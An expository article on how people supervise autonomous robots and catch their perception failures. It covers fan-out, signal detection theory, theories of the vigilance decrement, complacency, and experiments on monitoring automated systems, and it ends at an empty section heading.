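# Human supervision of autonomous robots and the detection of their perception failures

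## What a human supervisor does and how detection is measured

In human supervision of autonomous robots, a person oversees one or more machines that sense their surroundings and act on their own, and steps in when something goes wrong. The machines include search robots, drones, delivery robots and driverless cars. Some supervisors sit in the vehicle, but many work remotely, using a screen that shows maps, camera pictures and alerts. Much research aims to let one person supervise several machines at once. Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), noted that most working teams of the time still needed several people for one robot, and that reversing the ratio would cut costs and extend what people can do.

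Supervision depends on the supervisor noticing that a robot has gone wrong, and many important errors are in the robot's perception. Two lines of research are relevant to how well people catch these errors. Engineers use measurements of time to study how many robots one person can keep usefully at work. Psychologists have studied how well people notice rare signals during a long watch since the 1940s, counting the signals caught, the signals missed and the false reports.

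### Perception failures

A perception failure is a robot's wrong reading of its surroundings. For example, a robot searching a damaged building for survivors misses an object if it drives past a person under a blanket without detecting anyone. It reports a false object if it mistakes a shadow across a corridor for a wall. It applies a wrong label if it detects the person but classifies the shape as a heap of clothes, and it gives a wrong position if it recognises the person but marks them in the room next door on the map. Mistaking the shadow for a wall only causes a detour, while the other errors may delay a rescue or lead to a death.

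*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives the example of a simple robot that accepts a compass direction and a distance from its user. If the robot's odometer is inaccurate, it ends that leg of the journey too early or too late, which leaves it in the wrong position.

A robot can alert its supervisor to some of these failures, such as when its software computes a low confidence for a label, two sensors give conflicting readings, or the robot stops making progress. Other failures are silent, meaning they trigger no alert. If the search robot classifies the person as clothes with high confidence and drives on, the supervisor's display shows normal progress, and only an outside check can reveal the error. The same type of failure can be silent in one setting and reported in another, since the same wrong label may come with low confidence in good light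 and high confidence in smoke.

Olsen and Goodrich observed something close to a silent failure in their experiments. Users frequently saw that a robot was wandering into a dead end and redirected it before the robot detected a problem. Success was measured by how fast the robot closed the distance to its target, and it was still doing so at a good speed. A dead end is a fault of planning more than of perception, but it poses the same difficulty because every figure available to the robot looked fine while the task was going wrong.

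### Watching, checking and answering

Some supervisors watch continuously. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes a simulation in which participants watched the camera feeds of two ground vehicles that drove themselves over rough terrain on separate paths. Sometimes a vehicle needed no help, sometimes the participant could take over to drive faster, and sometimes the participant had to take over because the vehicle could not manage alone. Participants also flagged objects during the search. A person in this role can in principle catch any failure visible on camera, but they get no cue about when to look or which feed to check.

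Other supervisors check a robot's detections one by one. The robot presents a picture and a label, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it. This gives someone the chance to inspect every detection and helps catch false objects and wrong labels, but it does little to catch missed objects. If the robot fails to detect a person under a blanket, it has no detection to submit, so the supervisor can find that person only by searching the rest of the picture, if the interface shows it.

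A supervisor may also wait until a robot sends a request for help or an alert, and then respond. With driverless vehicles, this often takes the form of remote assistance, in which a person at a distance answers the vehicle's request or advises it while the vehicle keeps control of the driving. The supervisor spends no time on robots that are not in difficulty. However, this method cannot detect silent failures, in which the robot sends no request or alert.

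Real jobs combine these roles. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports a study in which participants supervised a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. They monitored its progress on a map, and when an alert came, they decided whether the robot needed help and, if so, placed a waypoint for it to follow. At the same time, they reviewed the robot's pictures of detected objects and used the keyboard to accept or reject the labels. Time spent on one duty is unavailable for the others, which is why the engineering literature starts from the supervisor's time.

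### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively. It rests on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably while unattended. Olsen and Goodrich define it with a curve: the robot's effectiveness declines with the time since its user last attended to it, and neglect time ends where the curve drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the supervisor takes to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and enter the command. The basic formula is

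fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot works acceptably on its own for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds. After serving one robot, the supervisor has 60 seconds before that robot needs attention again, enough to serve four others. Fan-out is therefore 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

The added 1 represents the robot the supervisor is currently serving, assuming it keeps working meanwhile. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, relax that assumption. They divide activity time by interaction time, where activity time is the time a robot makes effective progress after a command, including any part of the interaction during which it works. A car moves while its driver steers it, but its neglect time is close to zero, so one person drives one car. A factory robot stands idle while a technician sets it up and may then run for months, which gives a very high fan-out.

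Waiting time lowers fan-out. A robot in trouble often has to wait because the supervisor is busy with another robot or has lost track of the one that needs help. One version of the formula adds this waiting time to interaction time. If robots in the example wait five seconds on average, fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4.

Crandall and Cummings compared such predictions with behaviour. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze in eight-minute sessions. They scored a point for each object the robots carried out and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Teams of four to six robots did best, but none of the four prediction methods compared gave that answer consistently. One reason was that neglect time was not a fixed property of the robot. Participants with only a few robots tended to micromanage them and changed their routes when they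 seemed to move erratically, which shortened the periods of neglect. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports the same best range from a separate study with 16 participants. With eight robots, people could have left two idle and scored as well as with six, but only three did so.

The formula accounts for the time needed to service robots but has no term for the chance that a person notices a silent failure. For perception failures, this is a more serious limit than poor prediction. The maze study gave participants plenty to do but did not test whether they would catch a robot that had misread its surroundings. Its interface displayed a warning when a robot had reached its goal or an object, when it was carrying an object without orders to leave, or when it was still inside without such orders in the last minute.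 If no warning appeared, the system assumed the robot was making satisfactory progress. The simulated robots also knew their own positions without error.

Silent failures can even raise measured fan-out. The search robot that labels a survivor as clothes keeps moving and does not request help, so an observer records a long neglect time. Olsen and Wood's interaction time includes the time a user spends reviewing all the robots and choosing which one needs attention next, but it does not measure what the user sees. In the example above, a supervisor running five robots has no spare time to look more closely at one that seems to be doing well.

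### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The detection rate, also called the hit rate, is the share of actual failures that the supervisor catches. It can be very misleading on its own, because a supervisor who rejected every reading would catch every failure. Researchers therefore also measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct robot readings that the supervisor treats as failures.

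Signal detection theory explains how the two rates are related. Engineers developed it for electronic signals, and psychologists then applied it widely. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs of AI systems. In the theory, each reading gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that something is wrong, such as a poor match between a label and a picture. Failures tend to give more evidence than correct readings do, but the two ranges overlap, so the evidence is usually ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with made-up eye pressures. Healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50, so a doctor who measures 25 cannot be certain whether the eye has glaucoma.

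Two quantities then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average evidence from failures and the average evidence from correct readings, in units of their common standard deviation. It expresses how well the person can tell failures from correct operation. The criterion is the amount of evidence that the person requires before reporting a failure. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width, an investigator can recover the two quantities from the observed rates:

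d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A supervisor who catches 84% of failures and falsely rejects 16% of correct readings has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A c of 0 means the criterion is midway between the two averages, and a positive c means it is stricter. The formulas are not specific to people, and *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* uses d′ and c to score the choices of bees.

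A person whose sensitivity is fixed can get more hits only by accepting more false alarms. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who calls for further action whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% might find 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. With the same ability to recognise tumours, a radiologist who acts at 2% might find 95 of the cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of the healthy women.

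The distinction matters for the vigilance decrement, which is the fall in detection rate, or the slowing of responses, as a watch goes on. Researchers first reported it with a clock-like display whose hand occasionally moved irregularly. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object that most accounts since then have relied on falling detection rates and attributed the fall to attention, although a stricter criterion would also produce it. The supervisor with 84% hits and 16% false alarms might have a detection rate of only 69% an hour later. If the person has become more reluctant to report, with d′ still at 2, false alarms will have dropped to about 7%. If sensitivity has halved to 1 and the criterion still lies midway, they will have risen to about 31%. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so the two changes can be told apart only by the false alarms.

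### The best threshold when failures are rare

How strict should a supervisor be? Signal detection theory has an exact answer for anyone who knows how common failures are and what each outcome is worth. Let p be the prevalence, the share of inspected readings that are failures. For any piece of evidence there is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the reading is a failure than if it is correct. The supervisor does best to report a failure whenever this ratio exceeds

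threshold = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (payoff at stake on a correct reading ÷ payoff at stake on a failure)

The amount at stake on a failure is the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it, and the amount at stake on a correct reading is the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of a false alarm. Swets and colleagues credit the result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Reporting is the right choice if the reading is a failure, so its value grows with p, with the likelihood of the evidence under failure and with the amount at stake on failures. The value of staying quiet grows with the same three terms for correct readings. The threshold is the likelihood ratio at which reporting and staying quiet are worth the same.

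Suppose now that ten robots make 1,000 recognitions an hour between them and that 2% of these are wrong. The supervisor has 20 failures to find among 980 correct readings. Assume that the person inspects every reading, has d′ = 2, and has equal payoffs at stake on failures and on correct readings. The payoff ratio is then 1, and prevalence alone sets the threshold:

0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49

Before looking at a reading, the supervisor should put the odds of a failure at 1 to 49. Evidence that is 49 times more probable with a failure than without one makes the odds even. A report of failure is more likely to be right than wrong only when the evidence is stronger than that.

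The next step turns the ratio into a position on the scale of evidence. Put the average for correct readings at 0 and the average for failures at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. For normal curves of this kind the likelihood ratio at a point x equals e raised to the power 2x − 2. Setting it equal to 49 gives

2x − 2 = ln 49 = 3.89, so x = 2.95

This point lies 0.95 standard deviations above the average failure, and 17.2% of a normal curve lies beyond it. The ideal observer therefore catches three or four of the 20 failures an hour. The same point lies 2.95 standard deviations above the average correct reading, and 0.16% of that curve lies beyond it, so the 980 correct readings produce one or two false alarms.

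Under the assumed payoffs, the criterion that gives a 17% detection rate does better than every other criterion, even though a rate that low looks like negligence. The table below gives the expected numbers for one hour.

| Where the supervisor draws the line | Failures caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1.00, midway between the averages | 16.8 | 155.5 | 158.7 |
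| At 2.00, the average failure | 10.0 | 22.3 | 32.3 |
| At 2.95, the ideal threshold | 3.4 | 1.6 | 18.1 |
| Never reports anything | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |

A supervisor using the midway threshold catches most of the failures, but nine in ten of their reports are false. Using the ideal threshold leads to only about two fewer errors an hour than never reporting a failure, so a supervisor with d′ = 2 can add little when robots are right 98% of the time and all errors count the same. In many jobs errors do not count the same, and the threshold should be lower when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

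A low detection rate may or may not mean inattention. A supervisor who sets the threshold midway but checks only one reading in five catches about 17% of failures, as the ideal observer does, but raises about 31 false alarms an hour instead of one or two. The formula for d′ gives 2 for the ideal observer and about 0.9 for this supervisor.

False alarms may be too few to measure. Even the ideal observer would raise none in about one hour in five, and d′ has no finite value when the false alarm rate is zero. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe the same problem in classic vigilance tasks, where false alarms that start near zero cannot fall further, so a stricter criterion looks exactly like lower sensitivity. They recommend tasks that provoke more false alarms, and they mention prevalence, instructions and rewards as ways to shift the criterion. But such changes can make the measured detection rate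 a poor guide to how a robot supervisor performs on the job. If an experimenter raised the share of failures in the example from 2% to 10%, the ideal observer's detection rate would rise from 17% to 46%, even though its ability to tell a failure from a correct reading would be unchanged.

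## Theories of why people miss failures they are watching for

Most explanations of missed signals began as explanations of the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection rate over a long watch. The rate typically drops steeply during the first half hour, as Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s, and more slowly after that. This curve describes groups, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rarely fits individuals well. Theorists disagree about what changes in the watcher: the supply of attention, interest in the task, arousal or the criterion for reporting a signal. A supervisor of robots can also miss failures without any such change, by looking elsewhere when they happen.

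### Depleted attention

Resource theory, the most popular account, treats attention as a limited supply. Picking out a rare signal from a stream of similar events takes constant mental work, which uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. As the supply runs down, the watcher's sensitivity falls. The theory predicts that sensitivity falls faster in harder tasks, whereas a theory based on boredom predicts that it falls faster in easy ones.

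The main support for resource theory is a 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember of 138 conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell during the watch in the vast majority of conditions, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and it fell more in more demanding tasks. However, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, warns that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts of the very low false alarm rates mentioned earlier. Wohleber et al. (2019) tested resource theory outside simple laboratory tasks, on people controlling several unmanned aircraft. Hemmerich and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the decrement also occurs in realistic work.

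The main objection to the depletion theory is that nobody has established what resource is depleted. One proposal is the glucose available to active neurons, but in 2001 McAulay and colleagues found no effect of low blood sugar on sustained attention, perhaps because the brain can draw on stored glycogen. Another objection is that performance can recover quickly. In Mackworth's studies, an interruption such as a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in performance. Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that depletion does not fully explain such recoveries or how soon performance starts to fall.

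### Boredom and wandering thoughts

Underload theories hold that people watching an uneventful display get bored and begin to respond by routine or think about something else. A more engaging task should then slow the decline in detection. These theories also predict lapses, during which the watcher is as likely to miss an obvious failure as a faint one. Someone who had only lost sensitivity would still catch the obvious failures.

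In some experiments, people performed worse on one undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a flight-simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots about their state of mind at set moments during an approach. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters in the free time they could have used to plan the rest of the flight.

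Boredom does not easily explain why detection also declines in demanding tasks that people cannot do by routine. *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance* (2005) challenges the mindlessness theory and describes a test that the theory's proponents devised. To make responding routine, the test had participants press a button for every ordinary event and withhold the press when a rare signal appeared. A supervisor who responds only when a failure appears does the opposite, so the test's results may not apply to such supervisors.

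Later theories explain why attention drifts. According to resource-control theory, the supply of attention stays constant but control over it weakens, so unrelated thoughts take up a growing share. Hemmerich and colleagues find the theory's account of why control weakens rather abstract. The opportunity-cost model gives a more definite reason: people continually, and often unconsciously, weigh the value of a task against other uses of the same attention. If so, rewards should slow the decline, but in one experiment they improved performance only briefly.

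### Falling arousal

The arousal account holds that people perform best at a middle level of arousal, the body's general readiness to respond, and that a long, quiet watch lets arousal sink below that level. People should then respond more slowly even to obvious signals, and stimulants should help. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, report that caffeine and modafinil can substantially reduce the decline in performance during a watch without eliminating it. Caffeine also reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders.

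The theory is difficult to refute without a separate measure of arousal, because researchers can attribute a decline in an easy task to too little arousal and a decline in a hard task to too much. One experiment did find a pronounced decline under low and high mental load and none at an intermediate load, but the effect has not always replicated.

*Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks* (Carson, Menke and colleagues, 2025) also reports results that fit poorly with low arousal. It reanalysed data from 68 people tested over three days. In two vigilance tasks, the hit rate fell, as fatigue would predict, but responses became faster and correct rejections increased. People answered "no signal" more often, which the paper attributes to a mixture of fatigue, learning and memory effects.

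### A stricter criterion

People may answer "no signal" more often because they have learned how rare signals are. According to Craig's theory of probability matching (1978), watchers at first overestimate how often signals occur and report too many. With experience, the number of reports moves towards the number of actual signals. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. If hits fall only because watchers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, false alarms should fall too.

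The effect can be large. In the earlier example of 20 failures among 1,000 readings, the supervisor with the midway threshold makes about 172 reports and catches 84% of failures. To make only 20 reports, the supervisor must raise the threshold to 2.25, which yields 8 detected failures and 12 false alarms. The detection rate drops to 40%, but misses and false alarms together fall from about 159 to 24.

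Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported evidence against this explanation in 1963. They found that sensitivity fell even when participants knew how the signals were distributed and when they had to choose between alternatives, so their readiness to report could not affect the result. Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard, but the 1995 meta-analysis found losses in a wider range of tasks.

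### Modelling lapses

Lapses complicate the choice between lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion, because an inattentive person makes fewer reports of every kind. Some recent models therefore treat each judgement as coming from either an attentive or an inattentive state:

share reported = (1 − lapse rate) × (share reported when attentive) + lapse rate × (share reported by guessing)

Suppose a supervisor who, when attentive, detects 84% of failures and raises false alarms on 16% of normal readings. If the supervisor lapses on one reading in five and reports nothing during lapses, hits fall to about 67% and false alarms to about 13%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of about 1.6 instead of 2 and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed when the supervisor is attentive.

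Researchers can help separate these causes by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it at each strength, early and late in the watch. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its maximum because people sometimes miss even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes.

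Later results mostly favour explanations other than lost sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalysed data from 553 people in a different task and favoured the two causes named in its title. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decline to the same two causes. The strongest test is probably *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, because its design should have encouraged a loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in moving visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 judgements a minute. The data gave decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, and against a loss of sensitivity.

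*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* applies the two-state idea to a task in which participants decided whether a mark's position came from a narrow or a wide distribution. In the model, attentive observers compare the position with a cutoff on each side of the centre, and inattentive observers guess. The decline in performance came from a stricter criterion, lapses and a change in guessing, according to the fitted model. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls resource depletion "at best a qualitative and vague model".

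These are mainly sensory tasks, while a robot's supervisor often judges meaning, such as whether a label fits a picture. The decline may be smaller for such judgments. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* reports little change when people had to interpret sets of numbers. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that sensitivity does sometimes fall and that no single theory will explain every case.

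### Complacency and rational sampling

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after it has worked well. It concerns where attention goes, so even an alert supervisor can be complacent. People look where they expect trouble, so they check a robot less if it has always been right. Supervisors are therefore likely to miss more failures when the automation has a good record and when they have other work, even early in a watch. In Parasuraman's experiments, detection of automation failures suffered when participants had other tasks but not when monitoring was their only task. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people may also turn the freed attention to unrelated thoughts, but they leave open whether complacency causes mind wandering or mind wandering causes complacency.

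Looking less often can be rational. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should speak of complacency only when people check less often than an ideal observer would. A simple model shows why the ideal depends on reliability. Let each look cost k, let T be the minutes between looks, let f be the number of failures per minute, and let h be the harm for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. If every look reveals any failure present, a failure lasts half an interval on average before discovery:

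cost per minute = k ÷ T + f × h × T ÷ 2

A supervisor loses the fewest points on average by looking at a robot every T = √(2k ÷ (f × h)) minutes, where k is the points lost per look, f is the number of failures per minute, and h is the points lost for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a look loses 1 point and an unnoticed failure loses 50 points a minute. The supervisor should look every 2 minutes at a robot that fails once in 100 minutes, but only every 20 minutes at one that fails once in 10,000 minutes. The average delay in noticing a failure rises from 1 minute to 10, even though the supervisor is looking at each robot at the best interval.

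To demonstrate under-sampling, researchers need to calculate such a benchmark and compare it with how often people actually look, using an eye tracker or a record of which data they open. A low detection rate doesn't demonstrate under-sampling, because even the best schedule of looks will miss brief failures. The value of the failure rate f is also debatable, because supervisors have to estimate it from experience. A robot that is wrong 0.3% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of making 1,000 correct recognitions in a row. Silent failures make the estimate less accurate, because the ones nobody catches aren't counted. A supervisor who overestimates the robot's reliability may therefore look far too rarely, even if their sampling is sensible given what they believe.

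### One gaze and several video feeds

With several robots, even a perfectly attentive supervisor misses some failures. Suppose a person watches five video feeds in a fixed order for 4 seconds each. A full round takes 20 seconds, so each feed goes unwatched for 16 seconds at a time. If a failure is visible for 6 seconds, the supervisor misses it completely when it starts in the first 10 seconds of that gap. The chance of this is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. In general, for N feeds, looks of g seconds and a failure lasting d seconds, the chance is

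((N − 1) × g − d) ÷ (N × g)

or zero if the failure lasts at least as long as the gap. With two feeds it is zero in this example, and with ten it is 75%. Recognition adds further misses. A supervisor who notices 84% of the failures that come into view would catch only 42% of them with five feeds.

Shorter looks reduce the gaps. If each look lasts 2 seconds, the supervisor misses only 20% of the 6-second failures, but has less time to understand each picture. Persistent failures are much easier to catch, because a wrong label that stays on the map will still be there on the next round. A survivor whom the robot passes may be out of view by then.

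In the same example, if the supervisor skips a trusted robot on every second round, the chance of missing its failures rises from 50% to 72%, while the chance for each of the other four falls from 50% to 44%. If all five robots fail equally often, the additional failures missed on the trusted robot equal the additional failures caught on the other four. Skipping the trusted robot is therefore reasonable when it fails less often than the average of the other four and all failures are equally harmful.

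### Bainbridge's argument and the out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge criticised designers for automating jobs because they consider people unreliable, then leaving people to do the parts that could not be automated and to watch for failures. Vigilance research had already found that people cannot watch a display effectively for much more than half an hour if little happens on it. The supervisor must also take over in an emergency, using skills that fade without practice. When a computer decides faster or from more data than a person can, the supervisor cannot check the decision in detail and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

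Automation can make a system safer overall even when the supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If a robot makes 100 errors and its supervisor catches 80%, 20 go unnoticed. If a better robot makes 10 errors and the supervisor, now less attentive, catches 40%, only 6 go unnoticed. Bainbridge argues that designers cannot assume the supervisor will catch as large a share as before.

Psychologists call the difficulty of returning to an automated task the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris described it as a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness includes perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor who has lost this awareness may notice a failure late, or notice it and not know what to do. Gouraud and colleagues give the example of an Eastern Airlines crew who were concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice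 that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Display design can add to the problem. Before the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots had selected the wrong units for the descent, and only the selection button showed which units were in use.

### Limits in the architecture of attention

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible because of how the brain works. Sensitivity rises and falls several times a second with rhythms in brain activity, and the networks that support attention alternate with others that are active during rest and mind wandering. In their view, training, drugs or unusual motivation may help people manage attention but cannot remove these limits. Evidence from dolphins fits the idea that brain design matters. The animals kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours, which the researchers attributed to dolphins' ability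 to sleep with half the brain at a time.

The claim about perfection is easier to defend than a claim about how long a supervisor can work well, because fluctuations lasting a fraction of a second do not by themselves explain a decline over many minutes. Sharpe and colleagues restated the argument more cautiously in 2026 and called the existence of a hard limit an open question. They cite a review of occupational studies that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes, often with effect sizes (partial eta squared) above 0.70, and infer that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. That inference is too strong, because partial eta squared leaves out variation due to other factors, often including differences between people. But they call passive monitoring for rare failures perhaps the worst fit for human attention, which supports Bainbridge's argument even if no hard limit exists.

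Task structure, experience and feedback change the size of the decline in detection over time. In studies of lifeguards, experience affected the decline but did not eliminate it. Mackworth could reduce or remove it by telling participants how they were doing, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people reading mammograms whose sensitivity did not fall with time. Hancock argues that the decline arises because experimenters impose the watch on people. Letting people control the pace of a task can improve their performance, but a robot's supervisor often cannot choose when the next failure will appear.

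## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automated systems

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had an obvious motive to do well, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he did so in the laboratory. Later experimenters replaced the radar screen with gauges, autopilots and inspection software but kept his basic method, in which the experimenter decides when each signal or failure occurs and so knows exactly how many the watcher missed.

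### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's apparatus looked like a large clock with a single black pointer, which moved in small jumps about once a second. At irregular intervals, about 12 times in half an hour, it made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. The pointer made roughly 1,800 jumps in half an hour, so fewer than 1% required a response. A session typically lasted two hours.

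*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a survey of this research with tank crews in mind, puts the drop in accuracy at about 10% after the first 30 minutes. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Mackworth also tested a group who watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched again, and their performance recovered fully after the break. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect. These results favour short shifts, although even a half-hour shift is long enough for most of the decline to happen.

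Participants also missed many signals even before their performance declined. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces detection curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, participants detected about 85% of signals at the start and about 75% at the end. In the other two, they started at about 67% and 72% and ended slightly above 50%. In each laboratory, the initial miss rate was more than half the final one.

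Some features of the display affect detection throughout a watch. People catch more signals when each one stays visible longer, with most of the benefit coming in the first four seconds or so. Detection gets worse when ordinary events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. Adding robots to a fleet could therefore make failures harder to catch, both by leaving the supervisor less time to look at each one and by increasing the number of readings to inspect each minute.

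### The prevalence effect

People usually miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. This is the prevalence effect, and it matters for supervision because a good robot makes few errors. Baddeley and Colquhoun demonstrated it in 1969 with a row of six disks that appeared every two seconds. Participants had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of such trials ranged from 2% to 36%.

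Participants reported a higher proportion of the larger disks when these were more common, but they also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the effect came from a more relaxed criterion. *The vigilance decrement* states that the criterion became stricter as signals became more common, which does not fit the hits and false alarms it reports. For comparison, the ideal observer with d′ = 2 from the earlier example would catch 17% of signals at a prevalence of 2% and 76% at a prevalence of 36%.

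Time had a similar but smaller effect. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall during the session, and the criterion became stricter, especially when signals were rare. Average sensitivity across all conditions did not change. This fits Craig's theory of probability matching.

In many older experiments, a lapse of attention looked the same as a decision that there was no signal. To separate the two, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, required participants to classify every image as short or long, depending on whether it stayed on the screen for 1.64 or 2.04 seconds. Only 10% were long. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, participants gave fewer "long" answers, both correct and incorrect. Their criterion for answering "long" became stricter, while their sensitivity stayed the same. They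 also left more images unanswered, but this did not account for the change in criterion.

The failure rate during training can have a lasting effect. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, in several studies people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals were common or rare in the test. A supervisor who trains only on a robot's normal output may therefore start work at a disadvantage. Artificial failures, or test faults, are one way to raise the failure rate that supervisors experience.

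### Constant and variable reliability

A supervisor of automation often does other work while the machine handles most events, and has to catch the machine's mistakes, whereas Mackworth's participants had to inspect every movement of the pointer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, simulated the supervisor's job with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred in a window and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges showing temperature and pressure.

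When a gauge's pointer shifted from the centre, the computer normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it failed to react and a green "OK" light stayed on, so the pointer was the only sign of these silent failures. The participant then had 10 seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the right key.

Sixteen faults occurred in every 10-minute block. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number in each block, 14 (87.5%) for some and nine (56.25%) for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any fault it missed.

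After the fourth block, participants with alternating reliability caught more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed, while detection stayed low among those with constant reliability. The difference was statistically significant in all 12 blocks except the first. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used the same kind of flight simulation in two experiments with 40 participants. They also found that detection was much worse with constant reliability, after about 20 minutes with the automation. The difference disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch.

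Several simple explanations do not account for the 1992 result. The two groups had been equally good at the task when they did it by hand, and they responded equally fast. The alternating group did not neglect the joystick or the fuel to watch the gauges. Extra practice with failures does not explain the result either, because the computer missed an average of 4.5 faults per block for that group and either two or seven for the people with constant reliability.

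The 1992 report attributes the difference to complacency. It draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view of a device that people form when they first use it and strengthen each time it behaves the same way. Changing reliability should prevent such a view from forming. This is plausible, but complacency does not easily explain why participants who saw the computer miss seven of 16 faults in every block did no better than those for whom it missed two. The experimenters also inferred complacency from missed faults, without showing that participants looked at the gauges less often than an ideal observer would have.

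The last 20 minutes simulated a complete breakdown in which the computer caught nothing. Participants who had worked with constant reliability improved but did not reach the level of the other group. Before a breakdown, poor supervision can be hard to see in the overall results. If the computer catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches half of the rest, together they catch 15, or 94%. If the computer then stops working and the person still catches half of the faults, the combined rate drops to 50%.

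The main strength of such an experiment is that it can identify a cause. The experimenters controlled the reliability schedule and gave everyone the same instructions, so they could reasonably attribute the difference in detection to the schedule. However, the participants had only 10 minutes of practice and watched simple pointers. Even at the higher level of reliability, the computer failed twice every 10 minutes, which would be 96 failures in an eight-hour shift. The detection rates therefore do not show how trained staff would perform after months of watching crowded camera scenes in which failures are much rarer.

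Another experiment in the 1992 report tested less obvious errors. The computer took over one of the three tasks and occasionally performed it slightly badly, for example by letting the target drift or switching off a pump late. Participants reported 50% of these deviations when the computer ran the tracking task, 40% when it watched the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel. They reported from memory after finishing a block, and the experimenters deliberately did not ask after every block, so participants may have noticed some deviations without reporting them. The percentage was lowest for fuel management, the most complex task, where a late action is hard to recognise without following the whole process.

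### Overlooked objects and invented objects

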